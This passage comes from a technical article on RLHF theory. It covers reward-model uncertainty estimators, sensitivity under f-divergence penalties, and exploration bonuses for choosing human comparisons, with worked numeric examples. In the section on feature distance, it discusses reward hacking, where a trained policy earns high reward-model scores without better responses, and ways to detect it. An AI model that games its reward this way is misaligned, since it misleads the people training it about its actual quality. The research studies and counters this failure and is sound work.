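The standard error also gives the expected gap. Averaging (η/2) · Var_π\*(Δ) over repeated data collections gives (η/2) · tr( M⁻¹ Cov_π\*(φ) ), where φ is the feature vector. At η = 4, the expected gap is 0.002 if the optimal policy splits evenly between the typical answer and the one in the first row. With the same data and reward model, the expected gap is 0.05, or 24 times as large, if the policy splits evenly between the typical answer and the polished wrong one.

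Zhao and colleagues show that in the linear case D² is at most the largest squared length of this kind. Here the features are centred on each prompt's average, and their covariance under π₀ replaces M. The best possible choice of data reduces this bound to about the number of features. Even then, with 4,096 features, a typical error of 0.01 on the data allows an error of 0.64 on some response.

The formula assumes that the features include everything that matters. If people care about honesty and no feature represents it, s(v) can be tiny while the reward is badly wrong. Developers also usually train all the layers, so the features depend on the data. According to Liu and colleagues, valid inference for such models is largely an open problem when comparisons are chosen adaptively and annotators differ.

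### Ensembles of reward models

Developers train an ensemble of several reward models and take the standard deviation of their scores as the uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues reduce the training required by using LoRA, a method that freezes the base model and trains small added matrices. Their five-member ensemble for Llama2-7B required training only 1.25% of the parameters. The members of an ordinary LoRA ensemble were too alike, so the researchers added a term to the training loss that pushes the members' matrices apart.

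The ensemble with this term correctly predicted 72.0% of human judgements of helpfulness, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 68.5% for a single fully trained model. Its calibration error was also lower than the single model's, at 0.485 against 0.515, but these figures are hard to interpret because, by the usual definition, a model that rated every comparison 50:50 would score about 0.2 at this accuracy.

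A more useful test plots uncertainty against the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model on a summarisation task, where a larger reward model supplied the labels in place of r\*. The ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly up to a divergence of about 50, so it did little to separate good responses from those of over-optimised policies, whose divergences were roughly 50 to 100. With the added term, the uncertainty rose gradually over the whole range. Zhai and colleagues note that subtracting this uncertainty from the reward can make training too cautious about good responses that differ only slightly from the data.

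The standard deviation measures only the errors on which the members differ. Suppose five models overrate C by 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55. Their standard deviation is 0.034, but their average is wrong by 0.5, about fifteen times as much. This can easily happen when all members learn from the same comparisons and start from the same pretrained model. If annotators prefer confidently stated mistakes, every member will learn to give them high rewards.

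Raw standard deviations can also be too large. Two members may agree on every difference between responses while one scores all responses to a prompt 1 point higher. Their standard deviation is then 0.5, although they lead to the same policy. An evaluator can remove this offset by subtracting each member's average score on reference responses to the same prompt. Zhai and colleagues subtract only the average uncertainty over past samples, which does not remove it. A standard deviation estimated from five members is also noisy, with a relative error of about 35% for normally distributed scores.

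### Reward models that output a distribution

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM), train a single network to output a normal distribution for the reward, with the mean μ as the score and the standard deviation σ as the uncertainty. They average the Bradley–Terry probability over the two responses' distributions and maximise the likelihood of the annotators' choices. Training lowers σ on pairs the model ranks correctly and raises it on pairs it ranks wrongly.

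Sun and colleagues do not use σ itself as the uncertainty, and σ gave worse results when they subtracted it from the reward during training. They use the average overlap between a response's distribution and those of many other responses, where the overlap of two distributions is

√( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) ).

It is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate.

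PURM, built on Llama-3.1-8B, reached 84.2% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, against 82.9% for an ordinary reward model and 84.8% for the average of five. To test PURM's uncertainty estimates, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were wrong and then fell, while a five-member ensemble showed no such pattern. They also compared ordinary chat with five other datasets covering mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was higher on the unfamiliar datasets, while the ensemble's was about the same on all of them.

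The label test is weaker evidence than it seems. Reversing half the labels makes both responses in every pair equally likely to be preferred, so the fitted means move together and the overlap rises even if σ stays the same. A more serious problem is that the overlap depends on the means, so a greatly overrated response can look more certain than an average one, and such responses are a main source of the overestimate. With σ = 1 throughout, a response that scores the same as the others has an overlap of 1 with them, while one that scores 4 points higher has an overlap of 0.14. If the higher-scoring response's σ rises to 3, its overlap is still only 0.52. The overlap also compares scores across prompts, although pairwise comparisons don't determine the zero point for each prompt.

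### Calibrated prediction intervals

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give each score an interval with a guaranteed error rate. Their reward model predicts quantiles that divide the range of ratings a response could receive into slices of equal probability. The training loss for the 90th percentile, for example, penalises a prediction nine times as much for being too low as for being too high.

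The method then calibrates the model on a held-out set of rated responses. For each response, it finds the smallest k for which the narrowest block of k adjacent slices contains the actual rating. With 999 calibration responses and a target of 90%, the 900th smallest k becomes the number of slices in every future interval. If new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration set, their intervals contain the rating at least 90% of the time, even if the quantile model is poor.

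Pan and colleagues tested whether narrow intervals identify reliable scores. They ranked the test responses of three datasets by uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the model explained (R²) on the more certain half.

| Dataset | Random half | Deep ensemble | Best competing method | Calibrated quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
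| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

These figures show that the method ranks responses well by reliability, but they do not measure how often the intervals contain the rating. The test responses all came from the datasets, not from a policy trained on the reward model. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift in the responses during training could undermine the calibration.

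The three-response example shows how far coverage can fall after training. Suppose the intervals always contain the ratings of A and B and never contain the rating of C. On the reference policy's responses, coverage is exactly 90%, as intended. After training with C overrated by 0.5, C makes up 17% of responses and coverage falls to 83%. With C overrated by 1, it makes up 61% and coverage falls to 39%.

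The method also needs numerical ratings, which many preference datasets lack. Its intervals describe the rating an annotator would give, so they stay wide where annotators disagree, even if the average rating is known precisely. Their width therefore does not estimate Δ.

### Distance from the reference model's responses

Another approach measures how unusual a response is, without estimating its reward error. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) first train a reward model to keep only the information that helps predict preferences. They then compute the mean and covariance of its internal features over the reference model's responses. They measure how unusual a new response is by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of its features from that mean, weighted by the inverse covariance.

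If the features are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value. Miao and colleagues flag responses with a p-value below 0.01 and use the flagged share to measure reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without giving better responses. They tested four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets, and had GPT-4 label responses that were overcautious, off-target or repetitive. Measured by d², the labelled responses lay much further from the reference responses than the others. Neither Euclidean nor cosine distance separated the two groups clearly. The flagged share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

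The result depends on the special reward model. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in the features of a standard reward model were more scattered and did not reliably indicate reward hacking. For Llama2-7B, the two models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data (73.7% and 73.6% on helpfulness) but differed more on RewardBench (68.7% and 64.9%).

The distance resembles the standard error in the linear case, but it does not depend on the number of comparisons or their outcomes. Suppose that annotators compare n pairs drawn independently from the reference policy, with similar rewards, and that the features are centred for each prompt. The variance of a response's reward error is then about 2d²/n. At a distance of d = 10, the standard error is 0.14 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.014 with a million. The reward model may therefore score a response accurately even when its distance is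 large.

A small distance does not guarantee a small reward error either. Overrating B by 0.5 produces an overestimate of 0.46 and a gap of 0.064, but B makes up 30% of the reference model's responses, so it need not be an outlier. The GPT-4 labels covered only known kinds of reward hacking, so the experiments do not show whether the distance would detect new kinds.

### Choosing an estimator

| Estimator | What it needs | Cost when scoring | Main weakness |
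|---|---|---|---|
| Feature covariance | Features of the compared responses | One pass and a matrix product | Assumes fixed, sufficient features |
| Ensemble | Several trained reward models | One pass per member | Misses errors that members share |
| Distribution output (PURM) | Comparisons and a second output | One pass, plus overlaps with stored scores | Extreme scores can look certain |
| Calibrated intervals | Numerical ratings, some held out | One pass | Guarantee fails when the responses shift |
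| Feature distance | Reference responses and a special reward model | One pass | Ignores how much data there is |

The formulas for the overestimate and the gap require an error in reward units. The feature covariance and a centred ensemble provide one, subject to their weaknesses. Overlap and feature distance can only be used to rank responses or as a warning sign. An error in reward units must still be combined with the strength and form of the penalty. For penalties other than KL, Wu and colleagues treat the derivative of the function f that defines the penalty as part of the uncertainty.

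Some failures of an uncertainty estimate are visible without new labels. An estimate that is the same on chat, law and Japanese probably does not respond to unfamiliar material. One that levels off early in training cannot distinguish moderate from severe over-optimisation. For the feature distance, about 1% of held-out reference responses should be flagged, and a higher share means the normal approximation is poor.

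Detecting errors that all members of an ensemble share requires fresh human judgements of the trained policy's own responses. The evaluator compares the reward model's predicted win rates with the annotators' actual ones, and checks whether the discrepancies are larger where the estimated uncertainty is larger. In the example, the faulty model predicts even odds between B and C, but annotators would choose B 62% of the time. About 65 comparisons give a margin of error of 12 points, just small enough to detect this gap. A reward error of 0.1 would shift the win rate by only 2.5 points, and reducing the margin to that size takes about 1,500 comparisons.

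## Computing the sensitivity for the chosen penalty

Under the KL penalty, the policy's probabilities measure how strongly it reacts to a reward error, so the formulas for the overestimate and the gap needed no separate calculation of this sensitivity. Other penalties do need one, and Wu and colleagues provide it for a broad family of penalties.

### Penalties built from a convex function

An f-divergence measures the distance between two distributions with a convex function f for which f(1) = 0. For a single prompt, let u(a) = π(a)/π₀(a) be the factor by which the policy makes response a more or less common than the reference policy does. Then

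D_f(π‖π₀) = Σ_a π₀(a) · f( u(a) ).

The function f sets the penalty for changing a response's frequency by a factor u. Setting f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence used so far, which this literature calls reverse KL. Setting f(u) = −log u gives forward KL, which averages the log ratio over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to f does not change the divergence, because the ratios always average to 1 under π₀.

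The regularised value is now E_π[r] − (1/η) · D_f(π‖π₀). To find its maximum, consider giving response a slightly more probability. The policy gains r(a) per unit of probability and pays (1/η) · f′(u(a)) in extra penalty. At the optimum this net gain must be the same for all responses, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would raise the value. If λ stands for the common net gain, then

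r(a) − (1/η) · f′( u(a) ) = λ,

and solving for the probability gives

π_r(a) = π₀(a) · h( η( r(a) − λ ) ),

where h is the inverse function of f′. Because f is convex, h is increasing, so a higher reward always means a higher ratio.

The probabilities must add up to one, and this determines λ. For KL, f′(u) = log u + 1 and h(y) = exp(y − 1), so λ = (log Z − 1)/η and the formula becomes the familiar closed form. Most other penalties have no explicit expression for λ, and Wu and colleagues find it with a numerical solver. The sum of the probabilities falls steadily as λ rises, and the solution always lies between the lowest and the highest reward, each reduced by f′(1)/η, so bisection on that interval will find it.

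Summing probabilities over all possible texts is infeasible, but the sum equals the average of h( η(r(a) − λ) ) over responses drawn from π₀, so it can be estimated from a sample. The resulting λ is inaccurate if a few rare responses dominate the average, and estimating Z under KL has the same problem. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt raises λ by the same constant, so it still doesn't change the policy.

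### How a reward error changes the policy

Suppose that each reward changes by a small amount δ(a). The argument of h changes by η times the difference between δ(a) and the change in λ, so the policy changes by

dπ(a) = η · π₀(a) · h′( η(r(a) − λ) ) · ( δ(a) − dλ ).

The slope h′ therefore scales the response to a reward error. The first-order formula in the main text of Wu and colleagues' paper uses the trained policy instead of π₀ and has the wrong sign for the change in λ, but the appendix has the correct version.

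The changes in probability must add up to zero, which makes dλ the average of δ weighted by π₀h′. Wu and colleagues turn these weights into a distribution of their own:

π′(a) = π₀(a) · h′( η(r(a) − λ) ) / T̄, where T̄ = Σ_a π₀(a) · h′( η(r(a) − λ) ).

With this notation,

dπ(a) = η · T̄ · π′(a) · ( δ(a) − E_π′[δ] ).

The distribution π′ shows which responses are most sensitive, and the total weight T̄ shows how sensitive the policy is overall. Under the KL penalty, h′ equals h, so π′ is the policy itself, T̄ is 1, and the equation reduces to the one derived earlier for the path from π\* to π̂.

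Since h is the inverse of f′, its slope is 1/f″(u). A developer with access to both models can compute u, and hence the weight, from the probabilities the models assign to a response, without knowing λ or the reward. This assumes that training has reached the optimum for the learned reward.

### The gap for any penalty

The derivation for KL carries over with one change. On the path r_s from the true reward to the learned one, the slope of F, the highest regularised value, is still the average error over the current policy's responses, because the policy is optimal at each point. The second derivative is the sum of Δ(a) times the change in π(a), which by the last formula equals η · T̄_s · Var_π′_s(Δ). The same integration by parts then gives

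J(π\*) − J(π̂) = η ∫₀¹ s · T̄_s · Var_π′_s(Δ) ds ≈ (η/2) · T̄ · Var_π′(Δ).

The overestimate is about E_π\*[Δ] + η · T̄ · Var_π′(Δ). The linear term uses the best policy's ordinary probabilities, so h′ affects only the quadratic term. With many prompts, the product of T̄ and the variance must be averaged over prompts, because T̄ differs between them.

Wu and colleagues derive the approximation from the reward model's parameters. They show that, at the true parameters, the matrix of second derivatives of the value is −η times the average over prompts of T̄ · Cov_π′(∇r), where ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to the parameters. For a small parameter error, Δ is approximately the product of that error and ∇r, so the two formulas agree.

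### Sensitivity under common penalties

The table gives the weights as functions of the ratio u. The column h′/h is the sensitivity per unit of the policy's own probability.

| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) | h′ | h′/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | u | 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | u² | u |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | log(2u/(1+u)) | u(1+u) | 1 + u |
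| Chi-squared mixed with KL | u log u + (u−1)² | log u + 2u − 1 | u/(1+2u) | 1/(1+2u) |
| Reverse plus forward KL | u log u − log u | log u + 1 − 1/u | u²/(1+u) | u/(1+u) |

Under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, responses that training has made more common are more sensitive per unit of probability, but under the chi-squared mixture they are less sensitive. The mixture's weight π₀h′ is at most half of the response's probability under the reference policy, so a response that is rare under that policy cannot become very sensitive, whatever its learned reward.

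Wu and colleagues summarise the sensitivity of a penalty in two constants. C is the largest value of h′/h over all prompts, responses and rewards in the class (including mixtures of those rewards), and M is the largest value of T̄. Since T̄ is the average of h′/h over the policy's responses, M is never larger than C. C multiplies the KL bound on the gap when they extend that bound to other penalties. M appears in their bound for a second learning method.

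Both constants are 1 for reverse KL, and below 1 for the chi-squared mixture and for the sum of the two KL divergences. For forward KL they are at least 1, because T̄ is then the average of u² under π₀, which is at least the square of the average of u. The paper gives no values for Jensen–Shannon, but by the same argument both constants are at least 2.

For the chi-squared mixture, M is 1/3, which T̄ reaches when the policy equals the reference policy. C can be much larger. At η = 4, with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can make a response about one-ninth as likely as it is under the reference policy, and h′/h for that response is 0.82. A bound that uses C applies 0.82 to every response, although the average is at most 1/3.

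A constant below 1 does not show that a penalty is safer. Writing the KL penalty with f(u) = 3u log u lowers both constants to 1/3, but the result is the ordinary KL penalty with η divided by three. The chi-squared mixture has a similar effect near the reference policy, where its f″ is 3, compared with 1 for KL. At equal η, it therefore penalises small departures from the reference policy about three times as heavily.

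### Penalties outside the formula

The formula for the policy requires f′ to be invertible and to have no finite value at u = 0. The second condition keeps every probability positive. When f′ contains a logarithm, the reduction in the penalty per unit of added probability grows without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, so the optimal policy never drops a response.

Total variation, with f(u) = |u − 1|/2, fails the first condition because f′ takes only the values −1/2 and 1/2. Moving probability from one response to another incurs a penalty of 1/η per unit, however much has already moved, so the policy moves either all of it or none. In the three-response example (reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, true rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 0), B's true reward exceeds A's by 0.3. At η = 4 the threshold is 0.25, so the optimal policy always answers B. If the reward model overrates A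 by 0.06, the gap falls to 0.24 and the policy answers A 60% of the time. The sensitivity is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, so no expansion in small errors can describe this jump.

The pure chi-squared penalty, f(u) = (u − 1)², fails the second condition because the inverse of its derivative, h(y) = 1 + y/2, is negative when y is below −2. In the example, the formula still gives valid probabilities at η = 4, where the optimal policy is (0.516, 0.438, 0.046). Above η = 7.4 it would give C a negative probability, and the true optimum sets that probability to zero. At η = 8, C's probability stays at zero until its learned reward exceeds 0.022, so smaller overratings have no effect.

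Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) handle this case in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* by working directly with the function F and its derivatives, so they do not need an explicit formula for the policy. Their analysis covers any twice-differentiable f whose second derivative stays above a positive constant, including the f of the pure chi-squared penalty.

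### The example with a chi-squared mixture

The reward model still overrates C by 0.5. The first two columns of the table compare the KL penalty with the chi-squared mixture, both at η = 4. The third column uses the mixture with a larger η, for reasons explained below.

| | KL, η = 4 | Mixture, η = 4 | Mixture, η = 12.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy (A, B, C) | 0.366, 0.607, 0.027 | 0.540, 0.394, 0.066 | 0.389, 0.597, 0.014 |
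| Policy trained on the faulty reward | 0.311, 0.517, 0.172 | 0.503, 0.373, 0.124 | 0.296, 0.528, 0.176 |
| True reward of the best policy | 0.377 | 0.305 | 0.376 |
| True reward of the trained policy | 0.321 | 0.287 | 0.323 |
| Exact gap | 0.046 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| Quadratic estimate at the best policy | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Quadratic estimate at the trained policy | 0.071 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
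| Share of the attainable improvement lost | 85% | 86% | 85% |

For the mixture at η = 4, the solver gives λ = 0.026, and the best policy's ratios u are 0.901 for A, 1.313 for B and 0.658 for C. The slopes h′ = u/(1+2u) are 0.322, 0.362 and 0.284, and multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives weights of 0.193, 0.109 and 0.028. Dividing these weights by their sum, T̄ = 0.330, gives π′ = (0.585, 0.329, 0.086). An error of 0.5 on C has variance 0.0197 under π′, and multiplying this by (η/2) · T̄ gives 0.013.

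The KL penalty gives the same estimate. The mixture leaves C more than twice as common in the best policy but less than half as sensitive per unit of probability, and these differences cancel. The exact gaps still differ by a factor of three because the estimate uses the sensitivity at the best policy, and under KL that sensitivity rises as C becomes more common (until C has half of the probability). At the best policy, raising C's learned reward by 0.01 raises its probability by about 0.11 percentage points under KL and 0.10 points under the mixture, compared with 0.57 and 0.13 points at the trained policy. The weighted variance T̄ · Var_π′(Δ) grows more than fivefold along the path under KL but by only 22% under the mixture.

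This stability makes the mixture's gap easier to estimate. An evaluator can sample only from the trained policy. At η = 4, the estimate computed from that policy is 0.016 for the mixture, close to the exact 0.015. Under KL, the estimate is 0.071, which is 1.5 times the exact gap.

### What the smaller gap costs

At equal η, the mixture's best policy also earns less true reward than KL's, 0.305 compared with 0.377. Even the KL policy trained on the faulty reward earns 0.321. The largest improvement in regularised value over the reference policy's 0.27 is 0.017 with the mixture and 0.054 with KL. The mixture's gap is smaller than KL's, but it is 86% of the mixture's largest improvement.

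Raising η to 12.7 gives the mixture's best policy almost the same true reward as KL's at η = 4, and the advantage then disappears. The gap is 0.047, the trained policy gives C 17.6% of the time, and 85% of the attainable improvement is again lost.

For a strong penalty (small η), this share does not depend on f, because the gap and the attainable improvement are both proportional to η/f″(1). The share equals Var(Δ)/Var(r\*) over the reference policy's responses, as in the Gaussian case. In the example that is 0.0225/0.0261, or 86%. Changing the penalty cannot reduce this share as long as the policy stays close to the reference.

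The two penalties' results differ more when the errors are large. If the reward model overrates C by 1 instead of 0.5, the policy gives C 40% of the time with the mixture at η = 12.7 and 61% of the time with KL at η = 4. The gap is 0.22 with the mixture and 0.38 with KL, and the trained policy's true reward is 0.245 with the mixture and 0.153 with KL. The mixture has no such advantage when the reward model underrates a response. If it underrates B by 0.5, the gap is 0.107 with the mixture and 0.100 with KL.

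The difference comes from how much a high score can raise the probability of a rare response. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that a KL-optimal policy makes no response more than e^η times as likely as the reference policy does. At η = 4 that factor is 55. Under the mixture, the largest possible factor is 2.5 at η = 4 and 6.4 at η = 12.7. Forward KL has no such limit. At η = 4, a response that scores 1 while all the others score 0 receives at least 75% of the probability under forward KL and at least 98% under Jensen–Shannon, however rare it is under π₀. A single badly overrated response can therefore receive most of the probability under either penalty.

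A result on worst-case rewards leads to the same ranking. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that a policy that is optimal under a regularised objective is also optimal, without regularisation, for a reward that an adversary has chosen to make the best attainable value small. The adversary is penalised for departing from the given reward r by an amount that depends on the regulariser. For an f-divergence, this amount is (1/η) · E_π₀[ f\*(η(r − r′)) ], where r′ is the adversary's reward and f\* is the convex conjugate of f and has derivative h.

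The function h therefore determines both how the policy reacts to an error and which errors the worst case includes. Lowering one response's reward by 1 uses 13.4 times that response's reference probability from the adversary's budget under KL at η = 4, and 3.6 times that probability under the mixture at η = 12.7. Because large reductions use less of the budget under the mixture, its worst case includes rewards much lower than the learned one, and its optimal policy relies less on any single high score.

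These figures come from an example with three responses, and the mixture behaves very differently when applied to whole texts. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B models with a KL penalty at η = 10, and the models ended up with KL divergences between 12 and 35 from the reference model. The chi-squared term of the mixture, the average of (u − 1)² under π₀, is always at least e^KL − 1, which is above 200,000 even for the smallest of these divergences. With the mixture at η = 10, a policy that far from the reference would incur a penalty of more than 20,000 reward points, so the optimised policy would stay very close to the reference. Letting it move as far as the KL policies did would require an η thousands of times as large.

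### Did earlier work ignore the sensitivity?

Wu and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, earlier work considered only the accuracy of the reward estimate and not the sensitivity. They cite as examples a paper by Xiong and colleagues and the 2025 analysis of online learning by Zhao, Ye and colleagues.

The description fits Xiong and colleagues, whose analysis drops the curvature, but not the 2025 paper, in which Zhao and colleagues explicitly set out to exploit the "benign optimization landscape" created by the KL penalty. Their bound on the gap, like the one in the 2024 analysis by Zhao and colleagues, weights the squared error by a policy's own probabilities. Under KL these probabilities are the sensitivities, which is why neither paper mentions h′.

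Feng and colleagues come closer to the new formulation. They prove that under KL, at the optimum, the second derivative of the value with respect to the model's parameters is −η times the covariance of the reward gradients under π\*. Wu and colleagues' result has the same form, but with π′ in place of π\* and an extra factor T̄. Feng and colleagues also say that their method for choosing responses makes comparisons more informative in the directions where the value is most sensitive. So the idea of using sensitivity to guide data collection existed for KL more than a year before Wu and colleagues' paper appeared at a conference in 2026.

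The weights π₀h′ appear in the 2025 paper by Zhao, Ji and colleagues. They write the gap as the difference between F at the true reward and its tangent at the learned reward, which is a Bregman divergence. They bound this difference using the inverse of the penalty's matrix of second derivatives, whose entries are η · π₀(a)/f″(u), or η · π₀(a) · h′. They then replace 1/f″ with its upper limit, so the final bound no longer shows which responses are sensitive. This step requires f″ to stay above a positive constant, which is true of the chi-squared mixture but not of reverse KL, forward KL or Jensen–Shannon, where f″ falls towards zero as u grows.

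Wu and colleagues keep the individual weights and so extend the calculation to the penalties that the earlier step excludes. They give the first guarantees for online learning with general f-divergences, and they are the first to make π′ a sampling distribution for penalties other than KL. Their conditions exclude the pure chi-squared penalty, which those of Zhao, Ji and colleagues allow, so neither treatment covers all the penalties that the other does.

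Their description of the derivative as "part of the uncertainty" needs some care, because the weight multiplies the reward error and contributes nothing if that error is zero. An evaluator can calculate the weight exactly from u for a given policy. It is uncertain only when used as an estimate of the weight at the true optimum. In the example under KL, C's weight is 0.172 at the trained policy but 0.027 at π\*, because the reward error has already moved the policy.

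## Choosing which responses to have people compare

Remaining errors in the learned reward do the most harm on the responses to which the policy is most sensitive, so new comparisons should focus on those responses. Developers control this by choosing which policy generates the two responses in each pair. The ideal choice depends on the best policy, which nobody knows until the comparisons have been collected, so every procedure starts with a substitute and improves it as labels arrive.

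### How much the source of the responses matters

Suppose that the reward model in the three-response example keeps a separate score for each response. Annotators see n pairs, each made of two responses drawn independently with probabilities p(a). The true rewards are close, so all comparisons between different responses are about equally informative. Averaging the quadratic formula for the gap over repeated data collections then gives

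expected gap ≈ (η/n) · Σ_a π\*(a)(1 − π\*(a)) / p(a).

A term is large when the best policy often gives a response that the source rarely produces. If the source is the best policy, the sum is the number of responses minus one (2 here), whatever the true rewards are.

The table shows how many comparisons on this prompt it takes to reduce the expected gap to 0.01. The first case is the usual example. In the second, the reference policy produces B only 1% of the time (A 89%, C 10%) and η is 20, so the best policy produces B 82% of the time.

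| Source of the two responses | B at 30% in the reference, η = 4 | B at 1% in the reference, η = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 580 | 30,000 |
| Both from the best policy | 800 | 4,000 |
| One from each | 540 | 810 |

The source of the compared responses hardly matters under the strong penalty, because the best policy resembles the reference, but it changes the cost by a factor of 37 under the weak penalty. Drawing one response from each policy works well in that case because most pairs then contain both A and B, the two responses whose ranking matters.

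Using a poor substitute for the best policy can require many more comparisons. If the reward model underrates B by 1 in the first case, its policy gives B only 2.8% of the time, and drawing both responses from that policy would take about 3,700 comparisons instead of 800. The procedures below differ mainly in how they guard against this.

### Optimism

An optimistic learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to each learned reward and trains the policy on the sum. Zhao and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on online learning, analyse a version that uses numerical ratings. Each round has four steps:

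1. The current policy answers a new prompt, and an annotator rates the answer.
2. The learner refits the reward model to all the ratings so far.
3. It computes a bonus for every response.
4. It computes the optimal policy for the learned reward plus the bonus, under the usual KL penalty.

The bonus is b(x,a) = min{ 1, c · U(x,a) }, where c is a multiplier and

U(x,a) = max over r₁, r₂ of |r₁(x,a) − r₂(x,a)| / √( ξ + Σᵢ ( r₁(xᵢ,aᵢ) − r₂(xᵢ,aᵢ) )² ).

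The maximum is over pairs of reward functions that still fit the data, the sum is over past responses, and ξ is a small constant. U is large if two of these functions match on all past responses but differ on this one. For a linear reward model, U is at most the length of the response's feature vector under the inverse data covariance, the same length that determines the standard error.

The guarantee bounds the regret, which is the sum of the suboptimality gaps of all the policies used during T rounds. With high probability, the regret is at most of order η · d · log(NT/δ), where d is the eluder dimension. This dimension measures how much the reward model can still mispredict new responses over T rounds. The bound has no coverage coefficient, so it does not depend on how well the reference policy covers good responses.

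The proof uses the earlier bound for a reward that is never too low, under which the gap is at most η times the mean squared error on the trained policy's responses. The bonus makes it very likely that the reward is never too low, and the annotator rates responses from the trained policy itself. Any error that adds to the gap is therefore on responses the learner is sampling, and each rating reduces it. Without the bonus, this argument fails when the model scores a good response too low. If the score for B is too low by 1, the best policy gives B 61% of the time but the learner samples it only 2.8% of the time, so the learner corrects the error slowly.

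The total regret is then at most 4η times the sum of the squared bonuses. Older analyses added up the bonuses without squaring them. If the bonus shrinks like 1/√t, the sum of the bonuses after 10,000 rounds is about 200, but the sum of their squares is only 9.8. After a million rounds, the two sums are about 2,000 and 14.4.

In the example, a bonus of 1 on B and 0.1 on the other two responses raises B from 2.8% of the policy's responses to 51%. When the uncertain response is bad, the bonus makes the policy's responses worse. If C has a bonus of 1 and the others have none, the policy gives the worthless C 61% of the time until ratings bring the bonus down.

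For comparisons, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that regret has the same logarithmic growth under any penalty their policy formula covers. The learner draws one response from the current policy and the other from the previous one. A response's bonus is the average uncertainty of its comparisons with the current policy's responses. The regret bound has an extra factor C, the largest sensitivity per unit of the policy's own probability.

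The proof requires a large multiplier. Its square is 4e · log(NT/δ), so with a million candidate reward functions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 5%, the multiplier is about 17. A pair then needs roughly 280 direct comparisons before its bonus falls below the cap of 1. When nearly all pairs are at the cap, the bonus is almost the same for every response. Since a constant shift does not change the policy, the method then behaves like one without a bonus. Wu and colleagues set the multiplier to 0.1 in their simulations.

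The other obstacle is computing U, which requires solving an optimisation problem over pairs of reward functions in every round. This is simple for linear models but not for neural networks. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues also covers tasks with several steps, such as an agent's sequence of actions. For H steps, the regret bound gains a factor of H² and requires the further assumption that the model class can also represent the values of later steps.

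### Bonuses built from the attainable value

Several methods for language models avoid computing U by changing the reward model's training loss. They subtract κ · F(r) from the comparison loss, where F(r) is the highest regularised value that any policy can reach under reward r and κ sets the strength of the bonus. Training then favours reward models that fit the comparisons and also have a high F(r). The tutorial by Chi and colleagues has a section on this approach, which is called value-incentivised preference optimisation.

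In October 2025 Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that under the KL penalty this bonus does nothing. The reward models trained with and without it lead to the same policies. The closed form shows why. For each prompt,

r(a) = (1/η) · log( π_r(a)/π₀(a) ) + F(r).

The first part determines the policy, and the second is the same for every response. The comparison loss depends only on the first part, so training can raise F(r) by adding a constant to all the rewards without changing the policy.

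Li and colleagues show that the bonus is harmful for forward KL and some related penalties. F then contains, besides the constant, the average of log(π/π₀) over the reference policy's responses. This average is largest when the two policies are equal, so the bonus pulls the policy back towards responses that the learner already sees often. They extend the result to every penalty for which u · f″(u) is monotone, and give Pearson's chi-squared as an example. But for chi-squared, where f(u) = (u − 1)², the corresponding term is the average of u² − 1, which is smallest at the reference policy, so the bonus pushes the policy away from it.

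The negative result also depends on leaving the zero point of the reward free. If the developer instead requires the average reward under the reference policy to be zero, then under KL, F(r) equals KL(π₀‖π_r)/η, which is the largest improvement over the reference policy that the reward model predicts. For the true reward in the example, it is 0.054. The bonus now favours reward functions that predict large improvements, and the comparison loss counteracts this only where there are data, which is what an optimistic method needs. For other penalties, fixing the zero point gives a term that is zero at the reference policy and never negative, because f is convex. Value-incentivised methods can therefore explore, provided that they fix the zero point.

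Li and colleagues propose a different repair, the General Exploratory Bonus, which makes the reward inside F depend on the reference policy to offset the pull of the penalty. In the simplest versions, the bonus rewards the model for lowering the probability π of responses that the reference policy produces, using a decreasing function such as −π or 1/π. The bonus is an average over reference responses, so it needs no extra sampling. In practice, they apply it only to the rejected responses, so that the preferred ones keep becoming more likely. The practical versions of three earlier methods (SELM, XPO and VPO) are special cases of the bonus. According to Li and colleagues, those versions worked because their approximations departed from the theory.

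"Optimistic" has a narrower meaning here than in the regret bounds. The bonus favours responses that are rare under the reference policy, whether or not their rewards are uncertain. It can therefore favour a rare response that shares all its features with well-studied ones over a common response whose score is badly wrong.

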